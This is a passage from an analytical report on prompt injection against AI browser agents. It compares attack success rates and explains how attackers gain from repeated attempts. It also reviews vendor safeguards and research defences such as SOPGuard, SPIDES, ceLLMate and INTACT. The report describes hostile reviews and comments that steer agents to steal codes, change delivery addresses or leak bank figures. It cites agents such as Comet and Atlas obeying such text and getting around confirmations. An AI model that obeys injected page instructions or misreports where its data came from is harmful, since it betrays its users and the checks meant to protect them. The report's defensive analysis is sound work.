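| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |
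| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general injection test | 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general injection test | 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browsing | 129 scenarios, Anthropic's software | 0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Indirect injection | OpenAI's benchmark | 2.87% |
| Conventional agent, Iqbal's study | Browsing | 1,091 real pages | 73.1% |

Opus 4.6 has both the highest rate in the table and one of the lowest, so a ranking of models by these figures would mostly reflect differences between the tests. The number of attempts alone can change the order. If Gray Swan's 15 attempts were independent, a 2.0% success rate after all of them would mean about 0.13% per attempt. That would be far below GPT-6 Sol's 2.87%, but the two tests used different attacks, so the comparison would mean little.

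Researchers also define a successful attack differently. Anthropic counts attacks where the model follows the injected instruction. Iqbal counts attacks that get past the planner, while SOPBench requires the agent to write the exact private data the attacker asked for. A model that stops halfway through an attack could therefore fail one of these tests but pass another.

Comparisons within a single test are more informative. The fall from 5.5% to 2.0% on Gray Swan's test is good evidence that Opus 5 resists those attacks better than Opus 4.8. But a test becomes less useful as models improve. OpenAI says its latest models have already saturated the commonly used robustness tests, meaning their scores are too high to show differences between them.

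A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. According to Mowshowitz's summary of OpenAI's findings, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra. That doesn't show an effect on the injection results, but a model that suspects a test could be more careful than it would be on an ordinary shopping site.

Injection tests also miss some ways an agent can lose a user's money. In an experiment Iqbal describes, researchers asked Comet to buy a watch from a fake Walmart shop. In some runs, it entered the saved address and card details and completed the purchase without asking. Comet was doing what the user had requested, so a test that counts only departures from the user's request might not record a failure.

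None of the rates in the table is for Gemini, so they are no guide to how well Google's agent in Chrome resists injection.

### From one attempt to many

An attack that succeeds 1% of the time is more likely to succeed at least once if the attacker repeats it. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, all *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

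| Independent attempts | Chance of at least one success at 1% each | At 0.1% each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 200 | 86.6% | 18.1% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 39.4% |

If 1% of attacks succeed, an attacker who makes 69 attempts has a better-than-even chance of succeeding at least once. Cutting the rate to 0.1% raises the number of attempts needed about tenfold. The lower rate helps only if attempts are slow, expensive or likely to attract attention.

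The Opus 4.6 results show that real attempts are not independent. If they were, a 17.8% success rate per attempt would have put the chance of at least one success above 78.6% by the eighth try and very close to 100% well before the 200th. The measured rate after 200 attempts was only 78.6%, probably because some scenarios were much harder for the attacker and repeated attempts kept failing in those after soon succeeding in the easier ones.

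Suppose, for example, that a test has 100 scenarios, and the agent always obeys the attacker in one and never in the other 99. The average success rate is 1% per attempt. After 100 attempts at each scenario, the attacker has still succeeded in only 1% of them, compared with the 63.4% that the formula gives. The agent is fooled only if it encounters the weak scenario, and then on the first attempt.

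Attackers can also do better than the formula predicts because they can learn from failure, as SOPBench's rewritten attacks on BrowserOS showed. But a failed attack may also alert the user or the company, which can then block the page or train the model against the attack's text.

Repetition works differently when an attacker sends one message to many people. Anthropic's system card gives the example of the same hostile email arriving in a thousand inboxes. If each email has a 1% chance of success, the attacker should expect ten successes on average, whether or not the outcomes are independent. If they are independent, the number will usually be close to ten. But if every recipient's agent runs on the same model, and the model reacts to the email the same way every time, the attacker might fool either none of the agents or all thousand. A company could therefore see no successful attacks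 for months and then many at once.

### Instructions on live websites and harm to users

Unit 42 (March 2026) and Google (April 2026) published surveys of injected instructions found on live websites, and Iqbal also cites evidence of such text. People are therefore writing instructions for agents outside tests, but surveys alone can't show that the instructions work.

The number of pages is also a poor measure of the number of attackers, because one person can put the same sentence on thousands of pages through a shared template. The wording may suggest an aim, but a criminal, a prankster or a security researcher could publish the same instruction to send money somewhere. Showing that an agent obeyed requires evidence from the agent's side, such as a record of what it read and did next, and showing harm also requires tracing a loss to that action.

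Iqbal writes that attacks are "already manifesting in practice", but some of the examples are researchers' demonstrations, including Brave's Reddit test and what appears to be LayerX's CometJacking. These demonstrations are stronger evidence than a test on a model alone, because a product already in use followed instructions in hostile content. They don't show that a criminal used the same method on anyone.

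Cross cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, as proof that indirect injection can steal data without any action by the user. This too shows what was possible, and it is only indirectly relevant to browser agents because Copilot is a workplace assistant.

Cross also reports an IBM estimate that a breach caused by prompt injection costs $5.89 million on average. If the average comes from actual breaches, some organisations have lost money this way. But it doesn't show whether any of the breaches involved a browser agent, because prompt injection also affects customer-service bots, coding tools and other systems.

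None of this evidence identifies a person who lost money or data because a criminal's page misled their browser agent. There may be such people, but a bank or shop may see nothing unusual when an agent uses a customer's login. The user may not notice either, since the agent can report a normal result, as Comet did in Zenity's 1Password test. The companies that run the models are probably best placed to find victims, since their servers process both the hostile text and the model's response.

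### Does a low success rate make attacks rare?

The case for optimism is that training is making injection unattractive to criminals. Attack success rates have fallen in tests that compare different models under the same conditions. A planted comment reaches many people who aren't using an agent, and if only one agent in a thousand obeys it, an ordinary phishing email may pay better. The comment also stays online, where companies can find it and use it in training. Most criminals want an easy target, so even an imperfect defence can deter them.

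However, a determined attacker can subscribe to the same product and practise on their own accounts, where nobody else sees the failures, then send the victim only the version that worked. OpenAI's automated attackers show that software can do much of this searching. The same text may not work every time, and the company may update the model before the attacker uses it. But the attacker can reuse a successful attack on everyone with the same product until the company fixes the weakness.

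The test results are most reassuring for someone who lets an agent browse ordinary pages and has nothing that would attract a determined attacker. They are much less reassuring for an employee whose agent can make company payments. After 200 attempts, more than half of the attacks on Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface had succeeded even with safeguards. Newer models do better, but an attacker pursuing a large payment could make many more than 200 attempts. Iqbal therefore designs for the worst case, assuming that an attacker can get the model to follow any instruction it reads.

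## What do browser makers do to limit a misled agent?

If an attacker can get a model to follow any instruction, the browser has to limit what the model can do next. Browser makers restrict the sites an agent can use, keep the user's logins away from it, check its actions with a second model, and ask the user before important steps. They also train models to resist prompt injection, but the limits are there in case that training fails.

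### Agent Origin Sets in Chrome

Google has described its design in more detail than most of its competitors. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025) describes Agent Origin Sets, which are lists of the origins an agent may use during a task. The agent may read pages from "read-only" origins, and may also click and type on "read-writable" ones. If an advertisement comes from an origin on neither list, Chrome should leave it out of the model's input, so its instructions never reach the model.

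The planning model, which reads web pages and decides what to do next, proposes the origins. A separate gating function decides whether each origin is relevant to the user's task. Google keeps web content away from the gating function so a hostile page cannot influence it directly. The user can also share a page with the agent, but this does not let the planning model add other origins.

Chrome checks relevance again when the agent moves to a new origin, even if the page itself caused the move. OpenAI explains that checking only the first address in a link is not enough, because a link can start on a trusted site and immediately forward the browser elsewhere. An address can also carry stolen data to the server that receives the request. Chrome therefore lets the model write only addresses that are already known and public.

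Roesner and Kohlbrenner say it is unclear how Google decides which origins are relevant, or how well that decision withstands malicious input. The gating function doesn't read pages, but it evaluates proposals from a planner that does. A misled planner might propose the attacker's site as a source of discount codes, which would seem relevant to a shopping task.

The sets also allow data to move between the sites in a task. If a user asks the agent to book a trip using details from their email, the agent needs access to both the mailbox and the booking site. An attacker could then post a hotel review with instructions for the agent to copy other messages into the booking form. Origin Sets reduce the number of places data can go, but they don't ensure that the user wanted a particular transfer.

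Parker says the first version of Google's design tracked only the read-writable set, so it may have done little to keep embedded pages out of the model's input. That would be consistent with University of Washington tests a few weeks later, in which Gemini read embedded pages from other origins. Another possible explanation is that a gating function judged those pages relevant. In *Future Mode Part 2*, Berschadski (2026) still listed origin limits among Chrome's main protections in August, but did not say whether Chrome now enforces the read-only set.

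### The model that checks each action

Chrome's second main protection is the User Alignment Critic, a separate model that approves or rejects each action the planner proposes, based on whether the action serves the user's stated goal. After a rejection, the planner receives feedback and tries another approach. If it keeps failing, it can return control to the user.

The checker receives only metadata about the action, not the page's content. If the user asked for a summary of a Reddit thread and the agent tried to open a mailbox, the checker could block the action without reading the comment that misled the planner. But the missing content makes some attacks harder to recognise. The metadata may show that the agent is about to add an item to a basket, as the user wanted, but not that the page has substituted a different item. Parker does not list what the metadata contains, so it is hard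 to say which substitutions the checker would catch.

Parker writes that this design prevents web content from poisoning the checker "directly". A page may still be able to influence it indirectly. Brave's similar checker receives the user's request and the main model's response but no raw page content, yet Brave warns that a hostile page can shape that response to mislead the checker. The risk probably grows with the amount of free text the checker receives, so a long message that the agent proposes to send gives an attacker much more room than a button's label.

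Chrome also runs a classifier that checks every page the agent sees for injected instructions. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* describes two classifiers, one that checks incoming content and one that checks each action before it runs. Google and Anthropic say some attacks may still get through.

### Browsing without the user's logins

ChatGPT Atlas had a logged-out mode in which the agent used none of the browser's existing cookies. Atlas is no longer available, but OpenAI's newer browsers achieve something similar by keeping their cookies separate from those in the user's own browser. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, a user logging in to a site enters the password in a secure form that the model cannot see. Another model first checks the login page for signs of phishing.

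The login then remains available for later tasks until it expires or the user clears it, so the separation weakens over time. After a few months of errands, the cloud browser might be logged in to the user's accounts with a shop, an airline and an electricity company, and a misled agent could use all three.

Brave creates a new profile for its agent, so no cookies pass from the user's normal profile. Anthropic advises users of Claude in Chrome to set up a separate profile themselves, without access to banking, healthcare or government accounts. In Edge, by contrast, the agent can use existing cookies, according to Microsoft's *Browse with Copilot*, so it is automatically signed in wherever the user is. It cannot use saved passwords, autofill data or the user's digital wallet, but an attacker doesn't need the password to an account that is already signed in.

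### Blocked sites and narrower tools

Several products block their agents from certain kinds of site. Claude in Chrome blocks adult sites and known piracy sites, while Edge blocks adult and gambling sites. These categories include few of the accounts where a misled agent could do the most damage. Roesner and Kohlbrenner reported early in 2026 that Anthropic blocked banking sites entirely, but according to Anthropic's current guidance, Claude asks for permission before opening financial sites. Users can now get help with more tasks, but the protection depends on how they answer the permission request.

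Edge's recommended setting lets the agent use popular, commonly trusted sites without asking and requires approval for others. This helps against an unfamiliar site built for fraud, but less against a hostile comment on a popular site, the method Brave used to mislead Comet.

A browser can also remove powers the agent doesn't need. When Microsoft previewed Edge's agent, it disabled downloads and the window for choosing files, and blocked the agent from opening other programs or changing a site's permissions. Microsoft's *Considerations for Safe Agentic Browsing* (2025) adds that the agent had no access to data outside Edge. That restriction guards against attacks like the one in which Comet leaked files from the user's computer, even when the attacker disguises the instruction well.

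Firefox AI Mode had the most restricted design in the University of Washington tests, because its model received only the text of a page the user had chosen to summarise. A hostile page could still distort the summary, but the model had no way to act on another site. The same restrictions meant it could not fill in a form or compare two open tabs.

### Which controls each product has

The table gives the latest public description of each product as of December 2026. The Comet and Firefox entries are the oldest, so they are the least certain to match current versions. The sources for Comet are ICAI's *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant* and TestingCatalog's *Comet update centralizes data controls with Privacy Snapshot*.

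| Product | Logins available to the agent | Limits on sites | Before a purchase | Date of description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome auto browse | The user's own | Sites relevant to the task; asks before sensitive financial or health sites | Asks the user to take over the payment | July and August 2026 |
| ChatGPT cloud browser | Separate, but kept between tasks | Asks before each new site by default | Asks for confirmation | Late 2026 |
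| ChatGPT built-in browser | Separate | Asks before each new site by default | Asks for confirmation | 2026 |
| ChatGPT Chrome extension | The user's own | Asks before each new site by default | Uses OpenAI's own confirmations | 2026 |
| Claude in Chrome | Those in the Chrome profile | Blocks some categories; asks before financial sites | Anthropic's guides differ | August and November 2026 |
| Comet | The user's own | User can block sites or turn off web actions | Asks for permission | November 2025 |
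| Edge, Browse with Copilot | The user's own | Blocks some categories; asks before less common sites | Asks the user to supervise | August 2026 |
| Firefox AI Mode | None, but receives the page as the user sees it | Only the page the user chooses to summarise | Cannot buy | Early 2026 |
| Brave AI browsing | Separate profile | No browser settings, unencrypted pages or sites flagged as dangerous | Warns if the checker objects | May 2026 |

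Edge and Brave looked relatively safe in the University of Washington tests because they could not type into pages. Both now offer agents that can, although Brave's is an optional test feature, so the comparison no longer covers everything these browsers do.

Anthropic's documents conflict on purchases. Its *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, as it stood in August, lists them among the actions Claude may not take in any mode. The November safety page does not list them as prohibited and says users are responsible for any that Claude makes, so users cannot safely rely on the older prohibition to stop a payment.

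### When the browser asks the user

Chrome checks addresses against a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as those for banking and medical records, and asks the user before opening one. This check works even if the model has been misled, provided the site is on the list. Chrome is also meant to ask before a purchase, but recognising that a button will complete one is harder, and Parker says only that the agent "will try to pause" first.

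Google's help page *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* is similarly cautious, and warns that Gemini might complete a purchase without permission. Berschadski, writing for businesses, however, says Chrome requires "explicit human approval before any high-stakes action is committed." The help page is the safer basis for deciding what to let the agent do.

OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes a more informative confirmation, in which ChatGPT tells the user what sensitive information it is about to send, where and why. ChatGPT asks for this confirmation immediately before sending the information, even if the user has already approved the website or the task. This could catch a leak on a trusted site, but the explanation may also be wrong if the misled model writes it.

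Google calls monitoring the most important way for users to protect themselves, and says its safeguards are not a substitute. Willison criticised Atlas, writing that its main defence seemed to be expecting the user to watch the agent constantly. Supervision removes much of the benefit of delegating a task. OpenAI's cloud browser, for example, is convenient because it can keep working unwatched after the user has closed the computer. Even an attentive user may be too slow to stop an attack, since the calendar attack on Comet took less than a minute.

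### A purchase with a hostile review

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a black T-shirt for less than $30 from a shop where they have an account. A hostile customer review contains instructions to fetch a login code from the user's email, change the delivery address, and choose a more expensive shirt, and the model obeys them.

| Control | What it could stop | What could still happen | Useful work it blocks |
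|---|---|---|---|
| A browser without the user's logins | Reading the email; using the shop account | Changes to the order or address after the user logs in to the shop | Using a saved address or past order without a new login |
| Limits on relevant sites | Opening the mailbox | Changes within the shop | Finding a discount code in the user's email |
| A model that checks actions | Opening the mailbox; perhaps changing the address | Buying a shirt that looks right from the metadata | Legitimate steps it misjudges, such as sending a gift to a new address |
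| Blocking bank sites | A visit to the user's bank | All three of the attacker's actions | Checking the account balance before buying |
| Confirmation before payment | The wrong order, if the user notices | Theft of the code; a changed address saved in the account | Buying while the user is away |
| Constant supervision | Any step the user notices in time | Steps that are too quick or look normal | Most of the time the agent would save |
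| Page summaries only | All three actions | A misleading summary of the reviews | The purchase itself |

The address change is the hardest to prevent because it happens on a site the agent needs, and buying clothes normally involves a delivery address. If the agent saves the new address before the payment step, that address may remain in the account even after the user cancels the order. The browser should therefore ask the user before the agent changes the address, as well as before it pays.

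Origin limits could also block legitimate purchases. Shops often embed payment forms from another company's origin, and an agent cannot complete a form it cannot see. This matters less in Chrome, because Google wants the user to take over at the payment step anyway.

The controls work better together. Site limits could protect the mailbox, and a confirmation that shows the item, price and address could prevent the wrong order. But a confirmation tied to one button can fail if the agent finds another way to buy, as Atlas did in Zenity's Amazon test.

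### Do people read the warnings?

Roesner and Kohlbrenner argue that users do not reliably notice or act on warnings, and that frequent prompts make them behave less securely. They cite research from 2007 to 2010, including studies of phishing warnings in browsers and permission prompts in Windows. These studies give good reason to expect warning fatigue with agents, but they do not measure how often people would approve an agent's harmful action. The researchers' own simple injections often failed because the agent asked for confirmation, but the researchers knew what to look for.

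Brave asks permission when its checker flags an action as risky, rather than for each site. It says its experience of browser development shows that people learn to ignore repeated prompts that give little context. OpenAI's cloud browser asks about each new site by default, as does Edge in its strictest mode. Users of both can choose fewer prompts.

Users may pay more attention to prompts if they see fewer of them, but the browser then has to choose the right moments to ask. Microsoft's illustration of its relevance check shows Edge asking whether to continue to Wikipedia because the site might be unrelated to the task. Users will learn to click through such warnings if most are false alarms, and they get no warning when the checker misses an attack.

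Anthropic has also moved towards automatic approval. In the newer version of Claude's side panel, Claude by default screens its own actions and interrupts the user only when it judges that necessary. If it keeps blocking actions, it goes back to requesting approval for each step. The mode called "Act without asking" in earlier research is now "Skip all approvals", and Anthropic says nothing automatically checks Claude's actions in that mode.

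### Layered protection or avoidance?

Google and Microsoft argue for layered protection, in which one safeguard can catch what another misses. Google wants to make attacks difficult and costly, and offers researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating a breach of its agent's security boundaries. Anthropic reports an attack success rate below 0.08% for Claude Opus 4.8 with its current protections, in an internal test that combined attack techniques known to be effective.

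Layered safeguards help more when they fail independently. If three safeguards each miss one attack in ten, independently of each other, one attack in 1,000 gets past all three. If all three miss the same attacks, one in ten still gets through. Chrome's planner and checker both use Gemini, so they may share some weaknesses. A fixed list of banking sites would not share them, which is a good reason to combine models with ordinary software.

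Roesner and Kohlbrenner also want several layers of defense, but they doubt today's are enough. They argue that models cannot provide guarantees and that browser makers cannot rely on users to notice every attack. They therefore advise people to avoid agentic browsers until makers have better ways to separate sites and control how data moves.

That advice seems too broad for summarizing a page in a browser that has no agent able to act, or for comparing public prices in a fresh profile. It is much more persuasive when an agent can use its owner's email and bank account. The vendors partly agree. Anthropic strongly advises against using Claude in Chrome for financial accounts, legal documents, medical information or work accounts with sensitive company data. Microsoft tells new users to avoid banking and credit card details, even though its agent can help buy things under supervision.

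### Advice for organisations

In May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States published joint guidance on AI agents. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. It also suggests considering whether it would be less risky to use simpler automation or drop a low-value process. The guidance covers AI agents generally, but its advice on access applies to a browser agent with an employee's logins.

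Some of the vendors' suggested uses fit poorly with the advice to start somewhere non-sensitive. Berschadski proposes that finance teams let an agent log in to several billing systems and reconcile invoices. Company policies can limit what the agent reaches there, but billing accounts are sensitive. In an assessment of Comet, the United Nations University warns that a hijacked agent could bypass financial controls because other systems would treat its actions as the user's.

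Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published further interim advice on August 20. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the centre recommends sandboxing, human oversight and tightly controlled access, and formal guidance is still to come.

The research firm Gartner took a stricter position in December 2025, advising companies to block AI browsers until they could manage the risks. Companies with little tolerance for risk might need to block them for longer. Javvad Malik of the security training company KnowBe4 replied that blanket bans rarely last and recommended assessing each service, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* reports.

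Administrators can now limit which sites an agent uses instead of banning it or allowing it everywhere. Microsoft's *Configure browsing with Copilot* describes a preview for organisations in which the agent works only on sites the administrator has approved. If the list is empty, the feature is unavailable, and a blocked site stays blocked even if it is also on the approved list. Anthropic offers administrators similar lists. A company could start by approving only a few internal tools that contain no text from outsiders, although this would rule out the open-web research that many employees want an agent to do.

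## Can origin rules be enforced on the agent itself?

Current products mostly limit which sites an agent may visit and which actions it may take, but they rarely track where data goes. Chrome's Agent Origin Sets, for example, don't limit what the agent copies between two permitted sites. In January 2026, Trail of Bits recommended extending the same-origin policy to AI agents. Several research groups have built prototypes that attempt this or replace the policy with something better suited to agents.

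### Information-flow control

Information-flow control, a method dating from the 1970s, restricts where data may go based on where it came from. Software labels data when it enters the system, gives the same labels to anything derived from it, and checks the labels before the data leaves.

A label can record confidentiality, meaning who may see the data, or integrity, meaning whether an untrusted party could have influenced it. A bank balance needs a strict confidentiality label, and a stranger's comment gets a low integrity label. Confidentiality rules guard against leaks, while integrity rules guard against unwanted actions, such as a purchase that the comment suggested.

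The check has to run outside the model, because a comment may persuade a model but can't influence a program that compares two labels. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares the check to a reference monitor, a classic security component that must examine every attempt to use something protected. A reference monitor must also resist tampering and be small enough for people to verify.

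Keeping the labels attached to data is harder than checking them, because an agent can leak data without copying it. If an agent picks an option because of something it read, the choice reveals what it read, which researchers call an implicit flow. The agents that registered users for an event through their trade union leaked data this way. According to Narisetty and colleagues, most of these defences control actions well but handle implicit flows poorly.

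### SOPGuard's five parts

Wang and colleagues, who measured leaks between sites with SOPBench, also built a defence called SOPGuard and added it to the open-source browser BrowserOS. SOPGuard restricts the agent with roughly the same rule that browsers apply to scripts.

Suppose a user asks the agent to work out the average of their last three payments on `https://bank.example`. The user then asks it to reply to a thread on `https://forum.example`, where a hostile comment asks for that figure. SOPGuard's five parts work as follows:

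1. The label database stores each piece of data the agent has read or produced, the origins it came from, and the earlier entries it depends on.
2. Labelling happens when the agent reads a page. SOPGuard stores the payments with the origin (https, bank.example, 443).
3. Label propagation extends the label to new text. The average appears nowhere on the bank's page, but the agent calculated it from the payments, so it gets the bank's label too.
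4. Detection runs when the agent is about to type the average into the forum's reply box. SOPGuard compares the figure's label with the forum's origin, finds that they differ, and pauses the agent.
5. User confirmation comes last. A pop-up names both origins, and the agent types the figure only if the user approves.

Text that depends on several entries gets all their origin labels. If the entries have the origin sets *O*₁ to *O*ₖ, the text's set is *O*₁ ∪ … ∪ *O*ₖ. When that set contains any origin other than the destination's, SOPGuard asks the user, so a forum reply that combines a forum quotation with one figure from a bank's site triggers the pop-up.

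### Tracking labels through text the model has rewritten

The browser records which page the agent read, so the original label is reliable, but it has no record of which sources the model used for a sentence it wrote later. If SOPGuard assumed that every sentence depends on everything the agent has read, then after one visit to the bank, every form the agent filled in on another site would trigger a warning, even if the text was unrelated to the bank.

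SOPGuard instead has the agent's own model identify which stored entries each new piece of text depends on. To test this, Wang and colleagues had the agent read pages from two to ten origins and derive a series of results from them. Human annotators recorded the true origins of each result. The score was the number of origins that appeared in both the model's set and the annotators' set, divided by the number that appeared in either. GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3 averaged at least 0.955 at every setting. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini scored lower but stayed above 0.9 with up to eight origins. Assuming that each new piece of text depends on every stored entry scored poorly throughout.

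An extra label causes a needless warning, while a missing one can let private data through. Some omissions are harmless. For example, if text from the bank and an email account carries only the email label, SOPGuard still stops it from reaching the forum.

The larger concern is that SOPGuard relies on a model that the hostile comment may already have misled. If the comment can make the model disclose a figure, it might also make the model misreport where the figure came from. Wang and colleagues tried such attacks on 100 test cases. Attacks written by hand hardly raised the leak rate. Attacks refined by software raised it slightly but took far more attempts. The researchers acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist.

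The attacks had limited success partly because SOPGuard doesn't run the model when the text already matches a database entry. It takes the label directly from the entry, so exact copies may be better protected than paraphrases.

### What the zero measures

In SOPBench's tests, SOPGuard reduced BrowserOS's violation rate to 0.00, both with and without an attacker. Without SOPGuard, the browser leaked data in every run of some tests. The result is strong, but it is weaker evidence about data the model has summarised or reworded, because SOPBench counts only exact copies as leaks.

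The violation rate of zero also leaves out human error, because Wang and colleagues don't count a transfer the user approves as a violation. The result shows that private data did not cross without approval, but it doesn't show that a real person would have refused. Research on warning fatigue suggests some users will click "Approve" out of habit, and data can leak this way without raising the measured rate.

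Looking for hostile text instead would have worked less well. Wang and colleagues tested five injection detectors, and none had both few misses and few false alarms. WebSentinel missed at most 1% of hostile pages but flagged 6% to 44% of clean ones, depending on the site. BrowseSafe missed 41% to 64% of hostile pages.

SOPGuard did not noticeably reduce the agent's usefulness. On three general benchmarks and 100 harmless tasks involving two sites, BrowserOS scored about the same with and without it, and none of the differences was statistically significant. On the benchmark Mind2Web with GPT-5.4, for example, the score was 32.8% without SOPGuard and 32.4% with it. However, a small loss could have gone undetected with only five runs per setting, and many tasks failed even without SOPGuard.

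SOPGuard increased running time by 2.07% to 5.79%. At the low end, the average task took 135.1 seconds instead of 132.4. It also makes extra model calls, which cost money.

SOPGuard checks the agent when it writes text into a page. If the agent reveals a secret through its choice of which button to click, there is no text for SOPGuard to label. SOPGuard also does not stop harmful actions that move no data between origins, such as deleting an account.

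### Why a ban on crossing origins would fail

A strict same-origin rule would block much of the work people give to browser agents. Zverev and colleagues give the example of collecting laptop specifications from several shops and comparing them in a note-taking app. In their benchmark of ordinary tasks, 22 of 56 required moving data from one origin to another.

SOPGuard allows such tasks by asking the user for permission, which is safe but can be tedious. When the task was to check a speaker's usual price on another site, SOPGuard interrupted all 25 runs and made 33 requests in total.

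A system that interrupts the user less needs another way to tell which transfers the user wants. SPIDES relies on labels from website operators, ceLLMate obtains permission before the agent starts, and INTACT asks only about content from third parties.

### SPIDES: labels from the website

Zverev and colleagues published SPIDES in October 2026. It uses labels for parts of a page instead of whole origins, because a shop's page may contain the shop's own buttons, a customer's review and the user's card details. The website's operator labels each part to record whether the content is trustworthy and which sites may receive it. The user keeps a list of sites whose labels SPIDES accepts. SPIDES treats everything on other sites as public and untrusted.

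SPIDES hides untrusted or private content from the main model and shows a placeholder instead. A separate model without tools can process the hidden content. The main model can also retrieve the content, but SPIDES then treats every later decision as influenced by it.

The rules depend on the action:

- If untrusted content may have influenced the agent, SPIDES asks the user before the agent clicks, submits a form or opens a page on a trusted site, where the user may have an account.
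- Before the agent types into a form, SPIDES asks only if untrusted content may have influenced the agent *and* the data's label does not permit that destination.
- SPIDES never lets the agent run its own code in the browser.

In the speaker task, the agent could carry the product name between sites because nothing untrusted had influenced the decision. SPIDES needed no approval in 21 of the 25 runs. The same rule also lets through private data that the model discloses by mistake when no attacker is involved.

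The threat model covers hostile websites, comments by other users, and embedded content such as advertisements. It assumes that the user, the browser and the agent's software are trustworthy, and that the user has accounts only on the listed sites. It excludes attacks on the browser or the website itself.

Zverev and colleagues tested SPIDES on MicroNet, a closed set of 28 imitation websites with correct labels, using 56 ordinary tasks, 56 attacks and five models. In most attacks, the test software replaced the main model's choice with the attacker's if the hostile text reached that model. No attacks succeeded against SPIDES, while between 53.2% and 73.2% succeeded against SOPGuard, depending on the model. However, 26 of the 56 attacks took place within one origin, and SOPGuard was not built to prevent attacks of that kind.

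SPIDES completed 67.1% to 86.1% of the ordinary tasks. With GPT-5.6 Terra, completion fell from about 88% without a defence to 77%. With Claude Opus 5.5, it rose from about 58% to 67%, because SPIDES hid passwords and phishing messages from the main model and the provider's safety filters therefore refused less often. The estimated model cost was $0.37 to $1.42 per task, compared with $0.17 to $0.66 without a defence.

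SPIDES requested approval less often than SOPGuard in the speaker task but more often overall, averaging 1.84 approvals per completed task compared with 0.22, partly because it guards against more kinds of harm. When Zverev and colleagues made the other systems request approval often enough to give equal protection, SPIDES completed more tasks with up to eight approvals. They assumed that the user can always tell safe requests from unsafe ones.

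The main obstacle is that websites would have to add the labels and keep them accurate. SPIDES also can't always tell apart recipients on the same site, so it may let the agent send a private message to the wrong person.

### ceLLMate: permission for each kind of request

*ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) restricts the requests that the browser sends to a website. A click might open an email or delete it, depending on where the button is, but the resulting request usually shows which action it was. The website's developers or a trusted third party lists these requests with their meanings, such as "view cart" and "place order". They also write policies that allow a request, forbid it, or set a condition such as a maximum price.

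When the user gives the agent a task, ceLLMate uses a model to select the smallest set of policies that would permit the task. The model's only inputs are the user's request and the policies, so a hostile page cannot influence the selection. The user confirms the selection once, and it stays fixed for the session. ceLLMate also blocks requests to unrelated sites.

This is a sensible way to get permission for a cross-site task. A user who asks the agent to take a shopping list from Gmail and fill an Amazon cart has already named both sites. But people often don't name a site, and ceLLMate would reject a request like "purchase a coffee maker" for that reason.

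The threat model includes hostile websites and hostile content on trusted ones. It assumes that the browser has no malicious extensions and that the agent can't change browser settings or open local files.

In tests on 209 shopping, travel and software-development tasks, three models chose the right policies more than 94% of the time. They were less accurate at filling in conditions on shopping tasks, where the lowest score was about 81%. Even a correct condition may be too loose. For example, a limit of $50 per order permits two orders of $49, so ceLLMate can also count orders.

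To test the blocking, Meng and colleagues wrote 12 scripts that behaved like a fully hijacked agent on GitLab, a site for software projects. The user's tasks were only to comment on an issue and to upvote one. ceLLMate blocked all 12 scripts, which included attempts to delete a project and steal access tokens. Pages took 7.25% to 15% longer to load, although an agent usually spends much more of its time waiting for the model. The researchers did not measure how many ordinary tasks a real agent would still complete.

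ceLLMate doesn't track data. If the policy permits comments, a misled agent may post the user's bank details in one. It also leaves WebSocket messages unchecked, because their formats vary too much between sites.

### INTACT: what an element is and who made it

INTACT, the system Iqbal presents in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, needs no labels from websites. As the page loads, it records which company's script created or changed each element, such as a button or paragraph, and uses web standards to determine what the element can do. For instance, a link can open a page, but a plain paragraph can't do anything.

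The browser's own records are not enough to enforce origin rules on an agent. When an advertiser's script adds a button to a shop's page, the browser treats the button as the shop's. Across 1,270 real pages, standard browser attribution missed 58.7% of the elements that third parties had created or altered.

INTACT gives the model one page element at a time, with the user's request and a short log of earlier steps. Ordinary software then applies the model's answer only to that element. If a paragraph contains an instruction to press "Buy", the "Buy" button isn't in the model's input while it processes the paragraph, and INTACT doesn't allow it to click the paragraph. INTACT asks the user before the agent acts on any third-party element.

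Under the threat model, an outsider controls part of the page and can persuade the AI model of anything, but the site is honest. Iqbal ran a test on 1,091 real pages and instructed the model to obey the attacks inserted in them. INTACT's planner followed 12.8% of the attacks, compared with 73.1% for the conventional planner. At most, each attack that INTACT's planner followed would have led to a request for the user's consent.

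Ordinary tasks would rarely trigger such requests. Only 112 of the 1,091 tasks would have involved a third-party element, and about half of those concerned cookie notices.

Iqbal puts the loss of function at 3.7% of tasks, counting only those where a model acting as judge rated the conventional plan suitable and INTACT's clearly unsuitable. The judge rated 10% of INTACT's plans unsuitable, compared with 4.9% of the conventional ones, and gave no clear verdict on about a third of each. Nobody carried out the plans, so the true loss could be larger. Planning took a median of 83 seconds with INTACT instead of 2.5, though Iqbal estimates that running the model calls in parallel would reduce this to 12.5.

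Isolation this strict also makes cross-site work difficult. The planner can't compare two prices or copy an address from one page to another, because it never receives both. INTACT protects only a single page, so it doesn't cover attacks that span several sites. It also trusts whatever the site's own server delivers, which on a forum would include strangers' comments. A comment still couldn't direct the agent to another button, but the agent could follow a link inside the comment without asking.

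### How the four systems handle the bank figure

The last column returns to the hostile forum comment that asks for the average payment.

| System | Who supplies the rules | When it asks the user | The bank figure in a forum reply |
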